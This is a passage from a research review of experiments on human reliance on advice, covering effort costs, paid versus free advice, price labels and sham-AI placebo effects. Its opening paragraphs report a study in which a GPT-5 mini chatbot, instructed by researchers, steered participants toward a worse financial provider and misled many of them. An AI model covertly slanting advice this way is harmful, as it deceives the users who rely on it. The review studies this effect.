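A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then advised the participants. The model identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, but in the experiment they instructed it to promote one of the two, chosen at random. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

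Knowing that somebody stood to gain from their choice did not protect people from bad advice. In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to the participant's bank and said that a person playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on the choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% chose the better one. The warning was weak because participants did not learn which choice would earn the bonus, so they could not tell which way the bank would slant the advice. With a standard error of 4 points, the warning could also have had a modest effect that the study did not detect.

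Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting the worse provider did less damage, with 48.8% of their clients choosing the better one. In a smaller group advised by people who said they worked as financial advisers, 38.4% chose the better provider.

The chatbot also misled people who would have chosen well without it. Among people who had put at least 67 units per period into the fund, 87.7% chose the better provider when they had no advice, compared with 48.4% when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one.

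A wrong choice cost very little, though. At the experiment's exchange rate and average market growth, someone who invested all 100 units each period would lose about 6 pence by picking the worse provider. Few people would work through two fee schedules to save 6 pence, but they might take more care over a pension.

### The cost of checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how a person can sensibly accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right. In their model, a user either accepts the AI's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, or works out their own, which is right with probability P_H. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Working out an answer takes effort λ, measured in the same units as the reward and the penalty.

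Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average. Solving the problem is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If answering without the AI took no effort, the user would accept its advice only when it was at least as likely as the user to be right. When answering alone takes effort, the AI can be less accurate than the user and still be worth following. How much less accurate depends on the size of that effort relative to γ + β, the difference in value between being right and being wrong.

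Suppose the shopkeeper saves $60 if she treats the van correctly and pays a $140 penalty if she doesn't. Looking up the rules takes an hour, which she values at $30, and would give her a 90% chance of being right. The effort term is 30/200 = 0.15, so she does best to accept the answer from any assistant that is right at least 75% of the time. If the penalty were $540, the effort term would fall to 0.05 and the assistant would have to be right at least 85% of the time.

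A subscription fee that the user has already paid is a sunk cost, so it lowers both sides of this condition equally and cancels out. If she reasons this way, investment can change her decision only by changing one of the other quantities. For example, a high price might raise her estimate of P_AI, and practice with the assistant might make checking quicker and so reduce λ. If rejecting an answer feels like wasting the fee, that feeling discourages checking just as extra effort would.

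The model assumes that users know both probabilities, and it leaves out quick partial checks, such as looking up one doubtful date. Saving effort also cannot explain why Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who seem to have believed the AI, stopped saying "I don't know", which is about the easiest answer a person can give.

Some evidence supports the role of effort. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, participants relied on an AI appropriately when a decision took little mental work but tended to overrely on it when the decision took a lot. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, people asked the AI for help less often when money was at stake, as the model predicts. They asked on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.44 without.

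### Paying people to think for themselves

If effort is the obstacle, paying for it should help. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. The condition for accepting becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

When θ = λ / P_H, the bonus exactly offsets the effort on average, and users again accept the AI's advice only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

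In an experiment testing the idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence level, then either accepted the suggestion or picked an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving the item correctly on their own. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

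| | No bonus | Bonus on every item | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion, all items | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed accuracy. Much of the reduction came on photographs that the AI judged better than people did, so overreliance fell while underreliance rose. Part of the reduction was also only apparent, because with a bonus on every item, people chose to solve the problem themselves and then submitted the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of them may have agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money.

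With the targeted bonus, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people usually beat the AI. These participants also found the task more demanding and finished fewer items. The experiment shows that money can change how much people rely on AI. It is a less direct test of the theory, because the researchers varied the pay for independent work but not the effort it required.

Even without a bonus, people accepted only 22.1% of the suggestions on photographs where they usually did better, far below the 65% in the flight simulator and the 73% on the reasoning questions. Participants could see the photograph and the AI's confidence, which probably made weak suggestions easier to spot.

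### What people learn from seeing errors

A user can apply the effort-cost rule well only if they know roughly how often the assistant is right. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people revise that estimate. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

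The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids fell as errors increased, but only by 6 cents. On these terms, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per use and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and could not count on the success rate they had seen.

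Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people from using AI more than failures on complex ones. Bids did not differ reliably (23 and 25 cents), although people's stated expectations of AI fell further after the simple failures. A bid measures willingness to use a tool, and someone who bids low may still accept whatever it produces.

All the bids were below the tool's apparent value, which fits people's usual tendency to give advice too little weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which that tendency persisted even after people had learned how good they and their adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible results when the adviser was excellent.

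### Why studies of investment need a control group

A high rate of overreliance among paying or devoted users does not show that their investment caused it, because uninvested people also accept many wrong answers. If a survey found that subscribers accept 70% of an assistant's wrong answers, subscribing might have raised that rate by 30 points, left it unchanged or even lowered it. To measure the effect, researchers need a control group of people without the investment who receive the same answers to the same questions. They cannot use a baseline from another experiment, since the rates above range from 22% to 73% depending on the task and on what people could see.

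If people with no investment already accept 65% of wrong answers, investment can add at most 35 percentage points, and a realistic effect may be much smaller. A study in which each person judges one wrong answer needs about 330 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%, and nearly 1,400 per group for a rise from 65% to 70%. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that investment is harmless.

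No control group today is entirely free of investment, because many participants already use AI assistants and some pay for one. They may bring habits from those assistants to an unfamiliar one in the lab. Random assignment can still isolate the effect of a new investment, such as a fee that only one group pays.

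## Experiments on advice that people paid for

Gino ran three experiments in which people paid for some advice and got other advice free. All three used the judge-advisor procedure and asked when events in American history had happened. The advice came from 50 people, not from an AI. These advisers were from the same student population as the participants, so they knew about as much. Gino told participants where the advice came from and that paid advice was no better than free advice. Participants did not find out how accurate the advice was.

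### A fee for 15 answers

In Study 1, 73 students answered 15 questions about dates alone and then again with the option of advice. They then did the same with 15 new questions. Advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other, in random order. Each answer within ten years of the true date earned 40 cents, so a buyer needed ten more right answers out of 15 to recover the fee. Buying was nearly always a bad deal, but 41 students (56%) did it. When the advice was free, 69 took it.

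The average weight of advice was 0.72 when it cost money and 0.46 when it was free. Only about half the students bought advice, so the gap could reflect who chose to buy it, and Gino also looked at the buyers alone. Buyers who got free advice first gave it a weight of 0.40 and later gave paid advice 0.71. Those who paid first gave paid advice 0.74 and free advice 0.42. Buyers gave free advice slightly less weight than the whole group did, which counts against the idea that they follow any advice more.

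In Study 2, 88 people received all the advice automatically, and Gino deducted the $4 whether they wanted it or not. They gave paid advice an average weight of 0.62 and free advice 0.42. This gap was smaller than in Study 1 but still large, although the standard version of dissonance theory predicts little effect when nobody chose to pay.

Everyone in Study 2 received both paid and free advice, and the contrast may have widened the gap between the weights they gave each. On the first batch of questions, people who paid gave the advice a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.48 for people who got it free. On the second batch, after the groups had swapped, the weights were 0.63 and 0.36, so the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.27. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate for someone who has only ever used a paid assistant, although participants knew from the start that they would get both kinds of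 advice. Gino tested whether the order mattered and found no reliable effect.

These results are less certain than the published tests suggest. Gino's main comparisons used the average weight for each question, so they test whether the difference was consistent across the 30 questions rather than across people. Gino also ran tests across people, but the degrees of freedom in those tests, which depend on the number of participants, imply that they included only about 10 of the 41 buyers in Study 1 and 20 of the 88 people in Study 2. The analysis probably dropped anyone with a missing value. Another model of Study 1, which used all 1,520 available answers and adjusted for how unsure participants were of their first estimates, estimated the effect of paying at 0.25.

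### A coin toss to decide who pays

Study 3 dealt with selection more directly. After answering ten questions, 168 people decided whether to get advice before they knew whether they would have to pay for it. A coin toss then determined whether those who said yes paid for the advice or got it free. The price was $1 for half the participants and $2 for the other half.

| Price if the coin came up heads | Chose advice | Weight when free | Weight when paid |
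|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 44 of 84 | 0.38 (21 people) | 0.51 (23 people) |
| $2 | 36 of 84 | 0.47 (13 people) | 0.65 (23 people) |

Paying for the advice increased the weight people gave it by 0.13 at $1 and by 0.18 at $2. Everyone in a given row of the table had seen the same price, so the idea that people treat price as a sign of quality doesn't easily explain these differences. A sunk cost effect fits them better.

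Gino also took the higher weights at $2 as evidence for sunk costs, because wasting $2 should feel worse than wasting $1. But people who got the advice free also gave it more weight in the $2 group (0.47, compared with 0.38), although they had lost no money. This difference was only marginally reliable. It may reflect selection, if only people who particularly valued advice were willing to risk $2, or the higher price may have made the advice look better. Subtracting this difference from the increase among people who paid leaves 0.05 as the effect of the second dollar, and Gino's test found no reliable difference between the effects of paying $1 and paying $2.

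Participants also rated how accurate they thought each piece of advice was and filled in a questionnaire about dissonance. Neither measure predicted how much they used the advice (correlations of 0.02 and 0.03), and Gino concluded that sunk costs were the most likely explanation. But the questionnaire included statements such as "After I bought the advice I resented it", which made little sense to the 34 people who had got the advice free. The accuracy rating may also be a poor measure, because people usually follow advice more when they think it is accurate, and here the two were unrelated.

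### Whether the extra weight does harm

Gino measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether their answers improved. The best average weight for equally informed people is 0.5, and this allows a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. If the two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, a judge who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an expected squared error of

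(1 − w)² + w²

as a share of the error the judge would have made alone. The result is 0.50 at the ideal weight of 0.5. In Study 1 it is 0.503 for free advice and 0.597 for paid advice, so paying made the expected error about 19% larger. In Study 2 the increase is only 3%, because free advice at 0.42 was too low by nearly as much as paid advice at 0.62 was too high.

In Study 3, the $1 fee made the expected error about 5% smaller, because it raised the average weight people gave the advice from 0.38 to 0.51. The $2 fee made the error about 9% larger. These figures are only illustrations, because they assume that everyone gave the advice the average weight. If an assistant were much more accurate than its user, even a rise from 0.46 to 0.72 would reduce the expected error.

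Gino's participants could also compromise between two dates. Gino noted that many decisions do not allow a compromise and left open whether paying has the same effect on a yes-or-no choice.

### Doubts about the paper

Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 over data in other papers. Gino denies fraud and has taken legal action against the university. The Many Co-Authors project, which records where the data in Gino's papers came from, lists the 2008 paper on paid advice as *Paper #136*. Authors can use a paper's entry to explain why they did or did not retract it, or to describe plans to replicate it, but the recorded version of this entry has no author statements.

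The lack of a statement is not evidence that anything is wrong with the data. But Gino is the paper's only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data. The three studies are so far a weak basis for any conclusion about AI assistants, unless other researchers replicate the effect with their own data.

### Other experiments with human advisers

Gino describes two earlier experiments in which people paid for expert advice. Janet Sniezek, Gunnar Schrah and Reeshad Dalal (2004) asked people to estimate the prices of backpacks and paid them for accuracy. Participants could share part of this reward with their adviser before or after the task. Those who committed the money beforehand used the advice more and made more accurate estimates. Anthony Patt, Hannah Bowles and David Cash (2006) also found that when people paid an expert in advance, they found the advice more credible and used it more.

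Both results are in the same direction as Gino's, and they come from other researchers. But the advisers were experts, so participants had good reason to follow them, and the fee may have strengthened their belief that the advice was valuable. Accuracy also improved in the backpack experiment, which means the extra reliance brought people closer to giving an expert's estimate the weight it deserved, rather than distorting their judgment.

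Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *Ignoring Good Advice*, studied how much the adviser earns rather than how much the user has paid. They had 1,503 people guess coin tosses and answer questions from a visual IQ test, with scores determining each person's chance of winning a bonus. Participants could then submit a high-scoring person's answers instead of their own, and the researchers told them exactly how this would change their chances. About 25% of the time, participants rejected answers that would have improved their chances, and less than 3% of the time they accepted answers that would have reduced them.

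The researchers paid advisers either $0.50 or $100. Participants were 5.5 percentage points less likely to accept good advice from an adviser who received $100. If the same applied to AI companies, knowing that a company was making a lot of money could make users slightly less willing to follow its assistant, even while their own fees made them more willing. This is speculative, because envy of another person seems to have contributed to the result, and users may not envy a program.

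Ronayne and Sgroi also measured how prone each person was to the sunk-cost fallacy. They estimated that the least prone would follow good advice more often than the most prone, by 21 percentage points in the coin-toss task and 16 in the IQ task. A general measure of stubbornness did not predict who would reject good advice. The more prone participants probably followed good advice less often because they had put effort into their own answers and did not want to abandon them. Ronayne and Sgroi did not vary proneness to the fallacy experimentally, so other differences between people could explain the result.

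Past investment can therefore reduce reliance on advice as well as increase it. If the shopkeeper spends an hour working out the tax on her van before consulting a paid assistant, that work gives her a reason to keep her own answer, even though the fee gives her a reason to accept the assistant's. In Gino's experiments, participants put little work into their first estimates, so they had less reason to keep them after paying for advice.

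### Bidding for stock forecasts

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how people value and use paid advice from an algorithm. The first experiment involved 311 students at the University of Osaka. Each student saw ten graphs, one at a time, each showing a year of prices for an unnamed American stock, and forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, with one point off for every percentage point of error.

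The students could then buy advice and forecast the same ten prices again. One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm trained on the past prices of 83 companies. Another could buy the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third could buy the average forecast of 233 students. The students didn't know how accurate their source was, or that other groups had different sources.

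Hanaki and colleagues measured how much each student valued the advice by asking for the most they would pay per forecast, from 0 to 10 points. The computer then drew a random price between 0.1 and 10 points for each graph. If the student's bid was at least as high as the price, the student bought the forecast and paid the drawn price, not the bid. Otherwise the student got no advice and paid nothing.

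The method, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, gives people a reason to bid honestly. Someone who values a forecast at 4 points may have to buy it for 6 if they bid 7, or miss the chance to buy it for 3 if they bid 2. Because people often misunderstand the method, the researchers suggested that students ask themselves whether they would buy at 0.1 points, then at 0.2, and so on until the answer was no.

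The table gives the results of the first round of forecasts and bids. The gain is the average change in a student's accuracy score between the two forecasts when the student had bought advice.

| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid, in points | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Average weight of advice | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
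| Change in earnings after paying | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Highest bid that would not have lost money | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

The algorithm attracted the highest bids, although its lead over the analysts was only marginally reliable. Hanaki and colleagues had expected the analysts to attract the highest bids, in line with research on algorithm aversion. Buyers in all three groups lost money, paying about 3 points per forecast for a gain of roughly 1 point or less. Students who bought the algorithm's forecasts improved less than those in the same group who got no advice (0.07 points, compared with 0.50).

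The algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate, but with only ten forecasts from each source, the differences could be due to chance. *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports average first-round errors of 7.3% for the algorithm, 6.2% for the analysts and 6.0% for the students. None of the sources did better than repeating the last price on the graph, which everyone could see for free.

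Students gave the least weight to the average forecast of 233 other students, although buyers of this advice gained the most. They had good reason to rely on it heavily, because averaging many people's forecasts cancels out some of their errors. They moved about 80% of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts, which gained them almost nothing. Since they had no information about accuracy, they could only go by what they thought of algorithms, analysts and fellow students.

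The students saw their scores and the prices they had paid, then repeated the procedure with ten new graphs. Their average bids hardly changed. In the 2024 version, 30% of those advised by the algorithm raised their bids after losing money on its advice, compared with 21% of those advised by the analysts and 16% of those advised by the students.

### Feedback after every forecast

One explanation for these losses is that students had too little chance to learn. In a second experiment in February 2026, Hanaki and colleagues asked 201 students to make a new bid for advice in each of 20 rounds. After every round, whether or not they had bought the advice, students saw the true price, the advice, how much better or worse they would have done by following it completely, and how buying it affected their earnings. They also had to earn the points they spent by completing a simple computer task,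 because people may spend money more freely when an experimenter has just given it to them.

Bids started lower than in the first experiment, averaging 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts among students who saw the same descriptions of the two sources as before. Other students saw only a brief label, but their bids were not reliably different. The high bids for the algorithm in the first experiment were therefore probably not due to its impressive description. Bids then fell by about 0.04 points per round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the analysts, or less than 1 point over the experiment.

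Students still paid more than the advice was worth. In the first ten rounds, both kinds of advice improved their forecasts, but not by enough to cover the cost. In the last ten rounds, the gain from the algorithm's advice was no longer distinguishable from zero, and losses from buying advice grew. By then, the students' own first forecasts had improved by about 2 points, which left less room for advice to improve them.

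The students did learn, but mainly from accuracy rather than cost. They bid more for the algorithm after its advice had improved their forecasts, and less after their forecasts had improved without it. Feedback about earnings did not reliably change their bids or how much they used the advice. Subscribers might likewise notice when a paid assistant is helpful without asking whether a free one would have helped as much.

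Reliance on the algorithm was also lower than in the first experiment. The average weight was about 0.6 for the algorithm and 0.7 to 0.8 for the analysts. Because the analysts' advice had improved forecasts more in the first ten rounds, these weights matched the usefulness of the advice better than the equal weights in the first experiment. Students who had already bought more of the algorithm's forecasts gave new ones less weight, the opposite of what one would expect if repeated spending steadily increased people's commitment to a source.

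### Paying ChatGPT to detect AI text

In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) used the same bidding method with a chatbot. They gave 158 students 22 Japanese news articles and asked what percentage of each an AI had written. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the AI parts for some students, and the much more capable GPT-4o wrote them for others. Students could bid up to 500 yen per article for help with a second attempt. Half the groups bid for a chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to estimate the percentage, and half bid for a chat with another student.

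Students bid more to consult the chatbot than to consult another student, but the chatbot didn't help them more. Each answer earned a score from 0 to 100 based on how close it was to the true percentage. On the GPT-2 articles, final answers averaged 76.3 in the chatbot group and 75.9 in the group that could consult another student. On the GPT-4o articles, the averages were 67.7 and about 70. Students would have done better on these harder articles by always answering "50%", which would have scored 72.5.

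These scores include rounds in which students got no help because the price was higher than their bid. But having help in a round made almost no difference to accuracy (0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.9). Even so, students were more likely to raise their bids for the chatbot after seeing feedback on their results halfway through.

Students made their first bids before using the chatbot in the experiment, so paying for it cannot have caused the high opinion of AI that made them willing to pay extra. Trust could also be high among AI subscribers because people who already trusted AI were more likely to subscribe.

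### Separating the bid from the price

A bid shows how much someone expects to gain from advice, not how much they paid for it. Expected gain and payment are hard to separate in ordinary life because the people who pay for a subscription are usually those who value the assistant most.

Random prices separate the effect of paying for advice from the effect of valuing it. Suppose two students each bid 6 points for the algorithm's forecast, and the computer draws a price of 1 point for one student and 5 for the other. Both get the forecast, and their equal bids suggest that they valued it equally, but by chance one paid five times as much. If sunk costs increase reliance, the student who paid 5 points should move further towards the forecast.

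Measuring the effect of price requires comparing students who bid the same amount. A student who bids 4 buys only at prices from 0.1 to 4 and pays about 2 points on average, while a student who bids 8 pays about 4. Comparing students who paid a lot with students who paid a little would therefore mix the effect of the price with the effect of already valuing the advice more.

Hanaki and colleagues ran this test in the 2024 version of the stock-forecast paper. They used both rounds of the first experiment to estimate how the weight of advice changed with each extra point paid, holding the bid constant.

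| Source of advice | Forecasts bought | Change in weight per extra point paid | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 937 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Analysts | 783 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Students | 524 | −0.003 | 0.010 |

The price made no reliable difference for any source, and the estimates are fairly precise. For a price 5 points higher, the 95% confidence intervals rule out an increase in weight of more than about 0.03 for the algorithm, 0.08 for the analysts and 0.09 for the students. By comparison, people who paid $2 in Gino's third experiment gave the advice 0.14 more weight than people who paid $1, though much of that gap also appeared among people who had paid nothing.

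The conditions should have favoured a sunk-cost effect. Students paid for each forecast separately and saw the price just before deciding what to do with the advice. They also knew that the computer had drawn the price at random, so they had no reason to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

The amounts were small, however. Five points were worth 30 yen, or about 20 US cents, and students spent points that the researchers had given them. The final payment also depended on only one of four sets of forecasts, so most purchases did not reduce students' earnings. Gino's fees were similar, at 10 to 27 cents per question, but participants lost the money every time they paid. A monthly subscription costs far more than either. The test also left out purchases after which students moved their forecasts away from the advice or past it, which made up about a tenth of the cases in the first round.

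Everyone who received advice paid something for it, so the test also could not compare paid advice with free advice. It showed only that paying more did not increase reliance. Gino's results could still be right if reliance depends on whether people paid, regardless of how much. That would be odd for a sunk cost effect, since people should be more reluctant to waste a larger payment.

Students who bid more for the algorithm in the second stock-forecast experiment also relied on it more, a link that Hanaki and colleagues had not found in the first. Each extra point bid went with an increase of 0.03 in the weight students gave the algorithm's forecast, or about 0.06 after adjusting for confidence and past results. There was no such link for the analysts. The price paid could explain the link, because students who bid more also paid more on average, and the published analysis of this experiment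 did not separate the two. But the price had no effect in the first experiment, so it is more likely that students who already trusted the algorithm both bid more for it and followed it more.

Researchers could compare paid advice with free advice by adding one more random draw. After everyone had bid, they would charge a random half of the successful bidders as usual and tell the other half that their advice was free. If the advice came from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, the same design would also measure overreliance.

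## Experiments on price and quality labels

Subscribers to an AI assistant have spent money on it and know what it costs, and either fact could affect how they judge its answers. In the stock-forecast experiment, students who paid more for advice did not follow it more, but they knew that the computer had drawn the prices at random. A price that people believe is genuine might still affect their judgment, as might a label such as "pro" or "mini".

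### Discounted drinks and cheap painkillers

Baba Shiv, Ziv Carmon and Dan Ariely (2005) sold people an energy drink that was supposed to sharpen their thinking, then gave them puzzles. Some paid the regular price of $1.89 and others a discounted price of 89 cents. Those who got the discount solved fewer puzzles, although the drink was the same. The researchers thought people expected less from a cheaper drink, so they did worse.

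Because participants paid for the drink, the price they saw and the money they spent varied together. Rao (2005), in *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, reports that the gap disappeared when the researchers subtly alerted participants that price might be influencing their expectations. This suggests that the price they saw contributed to the gap. The alert did not change what anyone had paid, so the money alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

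Rao also suggests that low expectations could make people try harder if they had something to lose. Participants earned nothing for solving puzzles. Had they been paid, those given the cheap drink might have done better than the others. Similarly, a user who expects little of a free assistant might check its answers more closely. Rao cites evidence that drivers of cars with air bags make more injury claims than drivers who have only seat belts. Air bags may make drivers feel safe and drive less carefully, or riskier drivers may choose cars with air bags. If researchers found that subscribers accepted more wrong answers, subscribing might have made them less careful, or less careful people might be more likely to subscribe.

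Three years later, Rebecca Waber, working with Shiv, Carmon and Ariely, tested whether price affects pain relief. In the experiment, 82 people rated the pain of light electric shocks to the wrist before and after taking a placebo pill (Duke Today, 2008). Half read a brochure that described the pill as a newly approved painkiller costing $2.50 a dose. The other half read that the price had been cut to 10 cents, with no reason given. Pain fell for 85% of the full-price group and 61% of the low-price group.

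These percentages correspond to 35 and 25 people out of 41. The difference was statistically significant (P = .02), according to ShockMD's *Why it is better not to tell your patient the price* (2008), but its size is very uncertain with so few participants. Participants only read about the price, so the effect cannot be due to money they had spent. Nobody took the pill without seeing a price, so the experiment cannot show whether the high price helped or the unexplained discount did harm.

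Later medical studies also found effects of price. *Placebo and nocebo effects*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which a placebo cream relieved more pain when people thought it was expensive, and reports a similar effect in Parkinson's disease. More expensive medicines may also lead people to notice more side effects.

### Wine with and without payment

Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008), including Shiv, had 20 people taste wine in a brain scanner. Participants tasted three wines but thought there were five at different prices, as two of the wines were presented at both a high and a low price. People rated the same wine as more pleasant at the higher price, and a brain region associated with pleasure was more active. Shiv concluded in Stanford News (2008) that price changes the experience itself.

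Letting price influence a judgment can be sensible. Antonio Rangel, another of the researchers, argued in a Caltech announcement that it makes sense to combine an uncertain impression with other information about quality. But that information has to be good, and Rao cites a correlation of only 0.27 between the prices of consumer products and their measured quality. At that level, price accounts for about 7% of the variation in quality. More expensive versions of some products, such as hot-air corn poppers, were sometimes worse.

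In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) separated the price people saw from the money they spent. Participants earned €45 in a visual test, then took 108 sips of three wines that all sold for €12 a bottle. Before each sip, a screen showed a bottle price of €3, €6 or €18, and whether the sip was free or would cost the participant a tenth of that price. Each wine was served under every combination of price and payment, and participants rated each sip on a nine-point scale.

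The average rating was 4.19 when the screen showed €3 and 5.21 when it showed €18. Paying made almost no difference to ratings. The published estimates imply that people rated sips they paid for 0.06 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.08. The displayed price had about the same effect whether or not people paid.

This is the most direct evidence that the price people see can matter when payment doesn't, but the analysis covered only 30 of the 54 people recruited, mainly because many moved their heads too much in the scanner. Participants paid at most €1.80, from money they had just earned in the experiment. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because the statistical model did not allow for differences in how individuals responded to paying.

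A week later, the same people tasted the wines without seeing prices and rated them 5.03 on average. Compared with this, the €18 price had raised ratings by 0.18 points, while the €3 price had lowered them by 0.83. In a pilot experiment that did not deceive participants, Goldstein (*Half-Blind Tasting*, 2020) similarly found that a $5 price tag lowered ratings more than a $50 tag raised them.

In a field experiment at a public wine tasting in Basel, Christoph Werner and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. Visitors liked a cheap wine more when they were shown a falsely high price, but they did not like an expensive wine less when they were shown a falsely low one. It is therefore unclear whether high or low prices have more influence. If low prices do, people who pay for an AI assistant might judge it much as they would without knowing the price, while users of the free version might underrate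 it.

### Judging the record of a useless drug

How pleasant a wine tastes has no correct answer, so the wine studies cannot show whether price makes people's judgments less accurate. *Expensive seems better* (Díaz-Lago, Blanco and Matute, 2023) used a task that did have a correct answer. It asked 56 adults to imagine being a doctor and judge a new drug from the records of 50 fictitious patients, half of whom had taken it. The drug was useless, since 72% of patients recovered both among those who took it and among those who didn't. One group of participants read that the drug cost €2, and the other read that it cost €230.

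Participants rated how much the drug had helped, from 0 to 100. Both groups overestimated the benefit, but the average rating was 14.6 points higher in the €230 group. This is a distortion of trust, because everyone had seen equivalent evidence and the group that saw the higher price was further from the truth. The size of the price effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.11 standard deviations.

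People who saw the higher price also remembered more patients taking the drug (an average of 28.4, compared with 22.2 in the other group; the true number was 25). The screen showed the remaining medical budget after each patient, which may have made expensive doses more memorable. Someone who pays for each answer from an AI assistant might likewise remember its successes better than its failures, but this experiment did not test that.

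The higher price did not reliably change the number of patients that participants would have treated. Participants were asked to consider cost as well as effectiveness, so the expense may have cancelled out their higher opinion of the drug.

### AI aids that did nothing

Researchers have run similar experiments with sham AI, a system that does not exist or does not do what they claim. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words. They told one group that the program would adjust the difficulty based on their errors, and another that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. A third group expected no adjustment. All three groups got the same puzzles in random order.

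Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who believed the program was adapting to their errors expected to do better than the control group and rated their own performance higher afterwards. The webcam group's ratings did not differ reliably from the control group's. Neither description changed how many puzzles people solved. The control and error-based groups each solved 71%, and the webcam group solved 68%.

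In a second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and they again rated their performance higher with the AI. They actually solved about 24 each time (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it). On average, people underestimated how many they would solve when they thought they had no help, so the extra confidence from the false description happened to make their expectations almost exactly right.

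Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more help from the AI did somewhat better with it, relative to their performance without it (a correlation of 0.28). This doesn't show that expectations improved performance, because the researchers did not randomly assign those expectations.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested whether a bad description would have the opposite effect. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen, once with a supposed AI switched on and once with it off. They told half the participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress.

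Both groups expected the AI to help. Averaged across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 of 200 letters with the AI and 130 without it. They did slightly better when they thought it was on, getting 90.1% correct rather than 89.4% and responding 7 milliseconds faster. The description made no reliable difference to either measure. These gains are too small to matter much to someone using an AI assistant. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

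Some participants may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The participants who were not tested expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI. Those who were tested expected no reliable improvement in accuracy, though they still thought they would be faster. A label saying that a free assistant is less accurate might therefore have little effect on users who skim it.

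None of the aids in these experiments gave participants an answer to accept or reject. Kloft and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to testing overreliance, in which Steeven Villa and colleagues found that high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks. But taking a risk because of a supposed aid is different from believing a false statement it makes.

### One chatbot with three descriptions

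Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) used real chatbots in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

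After reading the descriptions, 88% of the first group believed the chatbot was caring, 79% of the second believed it was neutral, and only 44% of the third believed it was manipulative. People who had read the positive description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice as more effective. The descriptions had more effect on people who used the GPT-3 chatbot than on those who used ELIZA.

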